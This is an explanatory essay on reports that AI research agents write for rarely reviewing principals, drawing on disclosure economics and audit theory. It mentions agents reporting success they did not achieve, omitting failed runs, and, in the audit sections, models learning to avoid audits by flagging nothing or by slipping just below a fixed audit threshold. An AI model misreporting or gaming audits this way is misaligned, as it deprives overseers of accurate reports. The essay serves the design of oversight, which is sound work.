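# Designing reports for principals who review AI-driven research projects only rarely

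## Who reports to whom, and why reviews are rare

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by running code, using tools and reading the results, with little human input. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now give agents a growing share of their own research. The agents write code, start experiments, monitor them for problems and analyse the results. A project can run for days or weeks, and the person responsible for it may check on it only occasionally. That person may have little more than a written report to judge it by.

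A project's principal is the person or body that answers for it and decides whether it continues. The word comes from economics, where a principal hands work to an "agent" who knows more about it than the principal does. Since "agent" now also means a kind of software, it is clearer to call whoever writes the report the reporter, whether that is an AI agent, a human manager or a company. The problem is much older than AI. The reporter has seen the work and the principal has not, and the reporter chooses what goes in the report.

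### From the agent to the regulator

An agent in a research laboratory seldom reports directly to anyone who could cancel its project. It may not even report directly to a human, because agents can start other agents ("subagents") and collect their results. The top agent in such a group writes a summary for a researcher, who combines several summaries into an update for a research director. The director tells the board how the programme is going, and the company reports to a regulator. Everyone in the middle of this chain is a principal to the level below and a reporter to the level above.

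People near the top of the reporting chain make the large decisions about work done at the bottom. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that humans at the company still choose what to work on, which findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. The people who make these decisions therefore depend on accounts of work that they mostly did not do or watch.

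Each level has to shorten what it receives. An agent's summary usually leaves out crashed runs and the settings the agent changed along the way. The researcher's update drops most of the methods that failed, and the margin of error has probably gone by the time the director speaks to the board. A regulator reads about the company's models and safeguards, and may never learn that the project existed. Most of these cuts are reasonable on their own, since a director with thirty projects cannot read all their records. But the omissions accumulate, and nobody higher up can restore a caveat they never saw. People also pass up wrong numbers as easily as right ones, without the context that might have exposed the error.

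### A hypothetical project

Suppose a company wants to raise its model's score on a test. Over 12 weeks, its AI agents try 20 methods in 400 runs. The final report contains 60 numerical claims, and the principal, a research director, has one hour to review it. If the director does nothing else in that hour, there is time to spend one minute on each claim or nine seconds on each run.

Each method's measured gain has a standard error of 1 point, so chance alone typically moves the measurement up or down by about a point. A method that does nothing will show a gain of more than 2 points about once in 44 tries. If all 20 methods were useless and their errors were independent, the probability that at least one would show such a gain is 37%. A director who reads that "method 7 gained 2.3 points" therefore needs to know how many other methods the agents tried. If the board later hears that "a new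 method improved the score by over 2 points", that may be true, but it leaves out the number of methods tried and the standard error.

The same project supplies examples for the terms that any discussion of such reports needs.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or body that answers for the project and decides whether it continues | The director who decides in week 12 whether to pay for a second phase |
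| Reporter | Whoever writes the account the principal reads | The AI agent that drafts the final report |
| Run | One execution of an experiment, with its own settings and result | Run 212: method 7 on half the training data, gain 0.4 points |
| Log | The machine record of what the agents executed and what came out | The file with the start time, settings and result of run 212 |
| Attempt count | The number of runs, methods or analyses tried, including those the report leaves out | 20 methods and 400 runs, where the report describes 3 methods |
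| Selective reporting | Presenting some results and omitting others because of how they came out | The report covers the 3 methods that gained and omits the 17 that did not |
| Optimistic framing | Wording, ordering or emphasis that makes true results look better than they are | "Gains of up to 3 points", where 3 is the best run and the average is 1 |
| Fabrication | Reporting a number or an action that has no source in the work | A gain of 2.4 points on a test that no agent ran |
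| Misattribution | Reporting a real number as the result of a different run, metric or experiment | Method 12's gain of 2.4 points, credited to method 7 |

None of these definitions depends on intent. An agent that opens the wrong results file and copies a number from it has misattributed that number, whatever it was trying to do.

Someone with access to the log can look up a claim and see that it has no source, or that the source is a different run. This check doesn't catch selective reporting, because all 60 claims in the report may match the log while the problem is in the results it leaves out. To find it, the reader needs the attempt count or a list of everything the agents tried. Optimistic framing is harder to settle by lookup alone, because a reader who confirms that 3 points was the best run still has to judge whether "up to 3 points" was a fair way to put it.

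### Why continuous review is giving way

When people used language models mainly as chatbots, review was more or less continuous, since the user read one reply before asking for the next. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a move from such short exchanges to delegated tasks, on which agents can operate independently for minutes or hours. The tasks themselves have also grown. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the independent evaluator METR found that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure. (METR rates tasks by the time a skilled person would need, so the model's own working time may be quite different.)

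*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from usage records for Codex, OpenAI's tool for running agents. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of the year. At OpenAI, the median researcher generated more than 50 times as much model output in June 2026 as in November 2025, and researchers' reading time cannot have grown nearly as much.

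OpenAI measures agent work in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than humans worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Its next post, *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026), reported an October average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. The two figures have slightly different denominators, so comparing them gives only a rough guide to the growth. For over two thirds of researchers, the daily peak number of agents running at once averaged four or more.

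The October figure comes to about 46 hours of agent activity per researcher per day. To watch all of it in eight hours, a researcher would have to follow nearly six agents at a time and do no other work. At this rate, one researcher's agents would run for more than 2,700 hours over the 12 weeks of the hypothetical project, while the director would spend one hour on review. Running time is a crude measure, though. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a news report on the November post, cautions that it measures activity and by itself reveals little about the quality of the output.

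Agents need watching partly because they do not reliably succeed on their own. In its September post, OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge from session records whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Among successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, more than half over the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. In its November post, OpenAI used an updated method to estimate how often agents succeeded with no intervention. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models are only one possible reason for the rise.

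Even in October, about two thirds of the longer tasks either failed or needed a person's help. Someone has to find out which tasks those were, and the agent's closing message is an unreliable guide because agents sometimes report success they did not achieve. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI estimated unaided success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The higher figure matters for reporting because researchers used to watch experiments for problems themselves, and when an agent takes over that job, they learn about problems from the agent's reports.

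Researchers seem willing to accept this trade on a much larger scale. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A team that made this trade would have far fewer people to read what its agents produce. OpenAI's interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made output.

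These figures all show heavy delegation, but they don't measure the review interval, the time between two occasions on which a principal examines the project, for researchers, directors or boards. A researcher with four agents running may look at each of them every ten minutes or once a day, and the count of agent-workdays would be the same. An intervention also differs from a review, because a researcher can correct an agent's code mid-task without asking whether the project should continue. The interval probably lengthens further up the chain, where each person answers for more projects with the same number of hours, but this is an inference from arithmetic and hasn't been measured in these data.

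The evidence also comes largely from one company, OpenAI, which sells the agents and counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A measure from Anthropic suggests that OpenAI is not unusual. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To "lead" here means to complete most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

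### What a review is for

A principal may read a report to decide whether the project should continue, to catch faults in the work, or to keep the reporter honest. One hour of review can partly serve all three purposes, but each requires different information and different timing.

The decision to continue depends on how large the gain is, how certain it is, what the next phase would cost and what else the money could buy. OpenAI's median figure for October was $2,400 of agent use per researcher per day at list prices. At that rate, 60 working days cost $144,000 per researcher. A review for this purpose is most useful just before the next large commitment. Sometimes the agent can bring the decision to a person. The Rundown AI describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

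Catching faults requires much more detail, and it is best done early, because later work builds on earlier results. For example, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6. The next day it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others, after a sign error undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. In the hypothetical project, a fault in the scoring code in week 2 could spoil several hundred runs before the director reads anything in week 12. The director would be unlikely to find the fault in the report, because the affected numbers would look like any others. To find it, the director would have to check the log or have someone else do so in an audit, which is an examination of the underlying records by someone other than the reporter.

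The prospect of a review can also affect how a report is written. A reporter who expects the director to trace some of the 60 claims back to their runs has a reason to get them right, and to mention the 17 methods that failed if the director is likely to ask about them. This works even if the director finds nothing, as long as the reporter cannot tell in advance which claims will go unchecked. The pipeline repair is a poor model for this because Claude chose both when the review happened and what question the engineer had to answer.

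## What theory says about reports the reader cannot check

Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled what people disclose when they know more than their audience. The usual case is a seller who knows the quality of a product and a buyer who doesn't, but a reporter and a principal are in much the same position. In these models, whether a reporter would admit to failures that nobody could find depends in large part on whether the reader knows what evidence exists.

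### Why silence can count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. So the seller does best to state the true number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves essentially the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product.

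Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose a project has a grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the reporter knows the grade and can prove it. If the reporter stays silent, the reader assumes the project has the average grade of all projects whose reporters would stay silent.

| Step | Grades that stay silent | Reader's estimate of a silent project | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
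| 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | Grades 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 | Grade 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Grade 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

These are steps in an argument, and a reader who has followed it goes straight to the last one. Silence then means grade 1, so the reporter gains nothing by it. The argument needs several assumptions:

- The reporter cannot state anything false, and the reader can verify a disclosed result at no cost.
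- Disclosure costs the reporter nothing.
- The reader knows that the reporter has evidence, and how much.
- The reporter wants the highest possible estimate, and the reader knows this.
- The reader draws the sceptical conclusion, and the reporter expects it.

Even a small cost of disclosure stops the unravelling partway. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show that the reporter then discloses only if the gain over staying silent covers the cost. If quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, reporters facing a cost of 0.1 withhold everything below 0.2. In a research report, the equivalent may simply be the space or reader's time that disclosure takes up.

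Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. A director who reads about three methods with gains of 3.0, 2.3 and 1.9 points could likewise assume that the other 17 gained at most 1.9, but only if the director knows that there were 17 others. Milgrom acknowledged that his full-disclosure result requires the buyer to be able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying the case where the buyer cannot verify the number of data points, but did not pursue it.

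Grossman looked at warranties as a way to support claims that are impractical to verify. A car seller may be unable to prove how well its cars are built, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, and buyers infer poor quality from a weak promise. A company could similarly promise to pay if an outsider fails to reproduce its main result. An AI agent has no money of its own, so whoever deploys it would have to provide the warranty.

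### When the reader does not know whether evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect their firms' future earnings. In his model, investors don't know whether the manager has any information to disclose, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no information.

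Suppose again that quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the reporter has evidence of it with probability p. A reporter with evidence discloses any quality above a threshold t and keeps quiet below it. At the threshold, disclosing and keeping quiet must be equally attractive, so when the reporter keeps quiet, the reader's estimate of quality must equal t.

With probability 1 − p, the reporter has no evidence and the expected quality is 1/2. With probability pt, the reporter has evidence of a quality below t, and such qualities average t/2. The reader's estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two cases:

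t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying by the denominator and collecting terms gives:

pt²/2 + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

For p = 0.5 this reduces to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. For p = 0.9 it reduces to 9t² + 2t − 1 = 0, and t is about 0.24. Reporters withhold less when the reader is more confident that evidence exists, but they disclose everything only if the reader is certain. Even at p = 0.99 they withhold the worst 9% of results.

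When the probability p that a reporter has evidence is 0.5, a reporter whose evidence shows a quality of 0.1 stays silent, and the reader estimates the project's quality at 0.41. A reporter with no evidence gets the same estimate, although such projects average 0.5, because other reporters' concealment lowers the estimate for everyone who is silent. The reader's estimates are right on average across silent reporters but wrong about both projects. The share of silent reporters who are hiding something rises with p, from about 29% at p = 0.5 to about 68% at p = 0.9.

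In the hypothetical project, the director may not know whether the agents ever tried method 7 on a harder test. If the director thinks there is a one-half chance that they did, the agents can omit any result in the bottom 41% of the range. A list of which tests ran, even without results, would let the director distinguish a result the agents chose to omit from a test that never ran.

### Reporters who experiment in private

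In Dye's model, the reporter either has evidence or doesn't, and can't control which. A reporter who runs experiments can try again after a failure and stop after a success, so what the reader can infer depends on when the reporter decides how many experiments to run.

In Henry (2009), *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, the reporter fixes the amount of research in advance. The reader cannot see the amount but can work out how much research is in the reporter's interest. If the reader expects 20 results and receives 17, they take the missing three to be failures, so unravelling returns and the reporter discloses everything. The reporter has to do more research than if the reader could see the amount, and is worse off as a result. The extra research can still benefit society, so a rule that forces disclosure may do harm.

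*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models a reporter who decides after each result whether to run another experiment. The reporter wants approval whether or not a claim is true, and the reader wants to approve only if it probably is. The claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. Each experiment has a fixed cost and a fixed chance of correctly indicating whether the claim is true. The reader sees only the favourable results that the reporter chooses to show.

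These results can still persuade, because a reporter with a false claim fails more often and is more likely to give up. The value of a favourable result therefore depends on how easily the reporter gives up. If each experiment is right seven times in eight and one favourable result is enough for approval, the model gives these figures:

| Value of approval, in units of the cost of one experiment | When the reporter gives up | Probability that the claim is true, given one favourable result |
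|---|---|---|
| 4 | After one failure | 87.5% |
| 6 | After two failures | 81% |
| 8 or more | Never | 50% |

In the last row, the reporter keeps trying until something works, so the reader learns nothing from the result. The reader can ask for more evidence. When approval is worth six experiments, requiring two favourable results raises the probability to about 95%, but the reporter then gives up on 13% of true claims, up from under 2%.

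This remedy works only while experiments are expensive enough. At this accuracy, the reader must demand more favourable results than one eighth of the ratio in the first column, or the reporter will never give up. If the report has room for only 60 results, it cannot persuade once approval is worth the cost of 480 experiments. Suppose the reporter values approval at $144,000, the list-price cost of 60 days of agent use for one researcher at OpenAI's October rate. A report with 60 results then cannot persuade if an experiment costs $300 or less. If experiments are free, no amount of favourable evidence persuades. Agents that make experiments cheaper therefore make a selected set of good results less convincing, even if each result is as accurate as before.

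Felgenhauer and Schulte also describe a case where cheap experiments don't do this damage. If the reporter can win approval by showing either that the claim is true or that it is false, the reporter argues for whichever side has more evidence, and the cost of experiments doesn't change what a given number of results is worth. A director could try to create this situation by valuing a clear negative result as highly as a positive one.

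### When the reader knows how many attempts there were

The reader is much better off knowing the maximum number of experiments the reporter could have run. In Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, a reporter runs one experiment in public and may then run more in private. If the reader knows the limit, the reporter can use up the whole allowance, on uninformative experiments if necessary, and disclose every outcome to prove that none is hidden. Similarly, if the project's budget covered exactly 400 runs, a report that accounted for all 400 would prove that no run had been left out.

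Uncertainty about the limit can hurt the reporter as well as the reader. In an example from the same paper, the reader chooses a level of support of 0, 2 or 3, and picks 2 when the probability of success is between one third and two thirds. If the public experiment leaves that probability at one half, the reporter can run a conclusive test in private and disclose it only if it is favourable. If the reader suspected nothing, support would rise to 3 for good projects and stay at 2 for bad ones. A reader who suspects a private test will discount the original result. Dai and colleagues show that if the reader is uncertain enough about the limit, a reporter with this opportunity does worse than one who could credibly promise to run no more tests. But if the reader is almost sure what the limit is, the reporter can do nearly as well as with that promise.

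*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about selected results. It describes equilibria in which the reporter chooses which outcome to disclose, the reader takes that selection into account, and the reader ends up with the same beliefs as if the reporter had committed to a single experiment. This requires a reader who can work out how the reporter chose the outcome.

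Making every attempt visible can also change how many tests the reporter runs. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, models a company testing a product that the regulator is inclined to leave on the market. The regulator has a higher safety standard than the company. If the regulator sees every test, the company may stop early, because mildly bad results would lead the regulator to withdraw a product the company still wants to sell. If the tests are hidden, the company keeps testing, and it discloses results bad enough that it no longer wants to sell the product. Visibility helps the regulator if the two standards are close, but if they are far apart, both sides do better with hidden tests. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, also find that when the reporter designs each experiment, the reader gets better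 information from private experiments than from public ones, and the reporter persuades less often.

These results are a reason to be cautious about using the attempt count as a target. A reporter who expects the director to hold a high count against the project may stop at the first good result. In Herresthal's model, the harm comes from the company's freedom to stop testing, so a director could reduce it by specifying, before the project starts, a minimum set of tests to run.

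### The best of 20 useless methods

The size of the distortion in the hypothetical project can be calculated from its standard error of 1 point. If none of the 20 methods helps and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected average of the measured gains is zero, but the expected value of the largest is about 1.87 points. This figure is the integral of 20x φ(x) Φ(x)¹⁹ over all x, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The formula multiplies each possible gain x by the probability density that one of the 20 methods has a measured gain of x while the other 19 have smaller gains.

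A single useless method has a 5% chance of showing a gain above 1.64 points, the usual bar for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The chance that at least one of 20 does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The same calculation for other attempt counts shows how much a reader loses by not knowing the number:

| Independent attempts, none of which helps | Expected gain of the best (points) | Chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level | Gain needed to keep that chance at 5% (points) |
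|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1.64 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 14% | 2.12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 40% | 2.57 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 64% | 2.80 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% | 3.28 |
| 400 | 2.97 | Over 99.9% | 3.66 |

A report might claim that "method 7 gained 2.3 points". A useless method would do this well about 1% of the time if it was the only one the agents tried, but the best of 20 useless methods would do so 19% of the time. The top three of those 20 would be expected to show an average gain of about 1.47 points, so a report on the three best methods can also mislead, even though it would look more solid than a report on one.

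Selection also exaggerates gains that are partly real. Suppose the methods' true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same as that of the measurement error. The best-looking method should then show a gain of about 2.64 points, of which only half is expected to be real. Milgrom discusses the same effect in auctions, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the prize is worth.

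The figure of 1.87 holds only if the errors are independent, and in research projects they often aren't. If the agents compare all 20 methods with one measurement of the old model, and that measurement is as noisy as the others, every gain shares the same baseline error. The correlation between gains is then 0.5, and the expected best falls to about 1.32 points. But with a quarter as many test questions, the standard error would roughly double, and the expected best of 20 independent methods would rise to about 3.7 points. An agent that keeps whatever scores highest will therefore tend to favour small, noisy tests. A fresh test of the winning method largely removes the problem, provided that the agents report the new result however it comes out, because a useless method's expected gain on new data is zero.

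### How well the theory fits AI agents

The disclosure models describe a reporter who wants approval, knows what the evidence shows and anticipates how the reader will interpret a gap. An AI agent may instead leave out a failed run because its summary had a length limit or because it never reopened a results file. A sceptical reader may then judge an ordinary missing result too harshly, and the suspicion may not lead the agent to disclose more.

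Training could still produce behaviour close to what the theoretical models predict, whether or not the agent reasons about its reader. If graders prefer reports with good news, training may reinforce whatever habits produce them. Benchmark tests are needed to measure how often agents report results selectively in practice. Audits and penalties, which these models mostly leave out, would change what a reporter benefits from hiding.

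The models don't fully describe human reporters either. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and cites an estimate that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often they do. Possible reasons include fear of lawsuits and the value of a reputation for being forthcoming. An agent that starts each project with no memory of the last has less reason to protect its reputation, although the company that built it may care a good deal about it. The strategic models probably fit the upper part of the reporting chain best, where managers have budgets to defend and companies have regulators to satisfy.

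Selecting the best result inflates the reported gain at every level, even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose 20 subagents each test one useless method and report the result accurately, and the top agent forwards the highest score because the researcher asked for the best method. The expected gain in the summary is still 1.87 points. If ten such projects each send their best result upward and the board hears only about the best of those, it sees the best of 200 attempts, with an expected gain of about 2.75 points.

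## What theory says about how often and when to review

Models of disclosure mostly describe what a reporter will show when somebody is about to read the report. A principal can also choose how often to review a project and whether to announce the dates. Frequent reviews catch faults sooner but take more time. The timing of reviews can also change how the reporter behaves between them.

### What a long interval costs

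If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two reviews, it goes unseen for half the interval on average. In the hypothetical project, where the director looks only at the end of week 12, that average is 42 days. At OpenAI's October rate, one researcher's agents cost about $1,714 per calendar day, so a fault that spoils all their later work would waste $72,000 on average.

Suppose a review costs $2,000 and always finds a fault if there is one, and a new fault begins every 12 weeks on average.

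| Days between reviews | Reviews in 12 weeks | Cost of reviews | Expected waste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1 | $2,000 | $72,000 | $74,000 |
| 42 | 2 | $4,000 | $36,000 | $40,000 |
| 28 | 3 | $6,000 | $24,000 | $30,000 |
| 14 | 6 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| 7 | 12 | $24,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |

Let K be the cost of a review, λ the number of faults per day, w the waste per day from an undetected fault, and T the number of days between reviews. The total cost per day is K/T + λwT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2K/(λw)). If reviews become four times as expensive, they should therefore happen half as often.

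Real reviews miss some faults. If each review has an independent 70% chance of finding an existing fault, the average delay in finding it rises from 0.5 to 0.93 intervals, and the best interval falls from 14 days to about 10. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because a director who reads the same kind of report every fortnight may overlook the same bug in the scoring code every time.

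### When overstating does not pay

A reporter who expects checks may also write a more accurate report. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which only one party knows the outcome unless someone pays to verify it. His model helps explain why debt contracts are simple. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender pays to inspect the books only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. The lender checks bad news because borrowers gain by understating what they have. A research team that wants a second phase gains by overstating its results, so by the same reasoning the director would check good news.

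Checking every favourable report may be too expensive, but it may also be unnecessary. Overstating does not pay if:

gain < audit probability × detection probability × loss

Suppose a reporter gains 1 unit by overstating a result and loses 10 units if caught, and an audit catches the overstatement 70% of the time. The audit probability must exceed 1/(0.7 × 10), or about 14%, to deter overstatement. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies a similar condition to language-model agents, but in its version a reporter who is caught also forfeits the gain. This lowers the threshold to about 13% if misleading and honest reports take the same effort to write.

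The chance of detection depends on the kind of distortion. If an auditor who only compares claims with the log has a 10% chance of detecting an omission, even auditing every report gives an expected loss of 1 unit, equal to the gain.

The reporter's loss also has to grow with the number of overstatements. If the director traces nine of the 60 claims at random, each has a 15% chance of being checked, which is enough to deter a single overstatement. But if the reporter loses 10 units however many overstatements the director finds, overstating ten claims brings a gain of 10 units and a 69% chance of detection, for an expected loss of only 6.9 units. A director who finds one overstatement should therefore check the remaining claims and base the consequences on the total.

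### Surprise or schedule

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality changes over time, partly because of effort that nobody else can see. The firm profits from a good reputation, and a regulator can pay to inspect it and publish the result. If the firm knows the inspection dates, its incentive to work is strong just before each one and weak just after, a pattern known as "window dressing". The cheapest way to keep it working is to make an inspection equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one was.

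A regulator who mainly wants information should inspect on a schedule, because a random inspection may come too soon after the last one to reveal much new. To compare the two approaches using the model's incentive condition, suppose that a review's influence on the reporter halves for every four weeks it lies ahead, and that the reporter works carefully only while at least half of the full influence remains. Scheduled reviews can then be at most four weeks apart. Random reviews can be about 5.8 weeks apart on average, so almost a third fewer are needed. But a new fault would wait an average of 5.8 weeks for a random review, compared with two weeks for a scheduled one.

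When the regulator cares about both incentives and information, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. A director with thirty projects could leave each one alone for a fixed period after a review, then review some immediately and put the rest in a pool for random selection. Varas and colleagues also find that a schedule alone is best if inspections are cheap enough, since the regulator then inspects often enough to keep the firm working without random inspections.

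A director who can hold only one interim review must still decide when. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models a principal who cannot pay large bonuses and instead rewards good early work with better terms for the rest of the project, or punishes poor work by ending it. Waiting makes the evidence clearer but leaves less future work to offer or withhold. The gap between the expected results of working and shirking, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of time. A review after week 3 therefore distinguishes working from shirking half as well as a review after week 12, but leaves nine more weeks of work at stake. In this model, a very early review is worse than none because the evidence is almost all noise.

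### When it helps to wait

In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) studied partners who see only noisy signs of each other's effort. They found that if the partners are patient enough, reporting the accumulated information more often makes cooperation harder to sustain. This seems to favour long intervals between reviews.

One reason is that a director who frequently judges noisy evidence will punish many agents by mistake. Suppose a careful agent's work looks bad in 10% of weeks by chance, and a careless agent's in 40%. A director who stops a project at the first bad week would stop 72% of careful projects within 12 weeks. A director who reviews all 12 weeks together and stops only projects with at least four bad weeks would stop about 3% of careful projects and 77% of careless ones.

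The director could look every week and still wait to judge the project. In the partnership model, the benefit comes from withholding interim results from the partners, who have less reason to keep trying once they know that the record is already safe or already ruined. The reasons for finding faults early still apply. An engineer can check the log daily for broken code while the director waits for enough evidence.

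### Who really decides

A principal can review on the right date and still have little influence on the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, because a choice of her own could easily be worse.

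Suppose an hour with the report gives the director a 10% chance of learning enough to choose independently, while the agent understands the options 90% of the time. The director then makes the choice in 10% of cases and approves the agent's recommendation in 81%. In the other 9%, neither knows enough to propose anything. The director always has formal authority, but approving the recommendation is sensible when the director knows so little, as long as the agent's aims are reasonably close to the director's.

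When the principal is overloaded or a decision is urgent, real authority shifts towards the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to approve the annual report. In a version of their model where the principal investigates only after receiving a proposal, a short deadline makes the investigation cursory. A subordinate whose project the principal would reject may therefore gain by submitting it late.

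More scrutiny can also discourage initiative, because a subordinate who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with models of monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour. Checking whether a reported gain matches the log is monitoring in this sense, so the director can do more of it without discouraging initiative. Intervening often in the choice of which method to try next is riskier, at least with human researchers.

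The principal can also let work proceed without approval and keep the power to stop it. Stopping a project midway does some harm, so she would use this power only when she expects more harm from letting it continue. In a long AI project, she therefore needs a way to learn about serious problems before the next scheduled review.

### Who controls the trigger

Certain events can trigger a review. As Varas and colleagues note, restaurant inspections often follow a customer complaint. In a research project, the trigger could be a sudden jump in a score, a change to the scoring code, or spending above a set limit. If the event reliably accompanies a fault, the delay before a review may fall from weeks to hours. A fault that sets off no trigger still has to wait for a review held for another reason.

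Software can detect events like these from the log without relying on the agent's account. The incentives change if the agent's report determines what the auditor examines. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which a language model reports how much each part of an input influenced its answer. An auditor tests some of these claims by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. The tests are noisy, so even an honest claim loses points on average when the auditor checks it. If the auditor mostly checks the parts that the model calls important, the model can avoid the loss by calling everything unimportant.

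Paying a bonus for each reported influence that the auditor checks creates the opposite problem, because the model then gains by reporting influences that don't exist. Zhang and colleagues instead reserve part of the audit budget for checks that don't depend on the report. Every part of the input then has some chance of being checked, whatever the model reports, and the auditor can use the rest of the budget on the claims that look most important. Similarly, if the auditor checks only the runs that an agent flags as failures, the agent does better by flagging none.

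Self-reporting can work if an agent cannot avoid review by staying silent. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a principal who wants an agent to comply with a rule and disclose any breach. The best arrangement inspects the agent on a fixed cycle while it claims to comply, and suspends inspections while it admits to being in breach. An AI project could similarly audit the runs that the agent reports as successful and skip the full audit of those it admits have failed. The director would still need to check that the agent had not mislabelled good or inconvenient results as failures.

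### Whether penalties work on AI agents

The deterrence condition applies only if the reporter expects a penalty and wants to avoid it. An AI agent may do neither, and its task may end long before anyone audits the report.

Some evidence suggests that language models can respond to incentives. When Zhang and colleagues gave five commercial models an explicit description of the payoffs, the models switched almost completely between honest reporting and suppression as the audit rule changed. But agents on real projects seldom receive a table of payoffs, and a model that can follow one may not estimate the chance of an audit on its own or be influenced by what happens afterwards.

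Training could act as the penalty without the model needing to foresee it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to score well with an imperfect automated grader. They audited a share of the answers, replaced the grader's score with a more reliable one, and fined answers whose original score was too high. They varied the audit rate and the fine together to keep the expected fine constant. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% improved the models' win rate with independent judges by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with heavy fines barely beat no audits. Under the simplest deterrence theory, all these combinations should have worked equally well.

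A likely reason is that training responds to the penalties that actually occur, and rare audits produce few of them. If this carries over to research agents, a developer could not replace a 14% audit rate and a loss of 10 with a 1.4% rate and a loss of 100. The evidence is indirect, since these models had under two billion parameters and answered ordinary prompts instead of reporting on research. Wang and colleagues also found an early sign of evasion. When a fixed threshold determined which answers they audited, slightly more answers than expected fell just below it. Random audits were as effective per audit and gave the models no threshold to learn.

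Choosing between models is a slower substitute. A company could compare the audit records of several models and stop using those that overstate most, which would put pressure on developers even if the agents were indifferent. Within a project, the director could respond to a failed audit by narrowing the agent's permissions, such as by cutting its budget or requiring approval before it changes the scoring code. This limits the damage from the next fault even if the agent doesn't care about its permissions.

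If none of these changes the agent's behaviour, the case for surprise reviews largely disappears. Varas and colleagues show that when the regulator doesn't need to motivate effort, it is best to schedule each inspection for when the information is worth its cost. The best interval between reviews can still be calculated the same way, because an accidental fault wastes the same amount of money whatever the agent's motives. The problem of real authority also remains, since it arises from what the director doesn't know. Surprise audits may still improve the reports of managers and companies further up the reporting chain.

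## Benchmark tests of papers written by AI research agents

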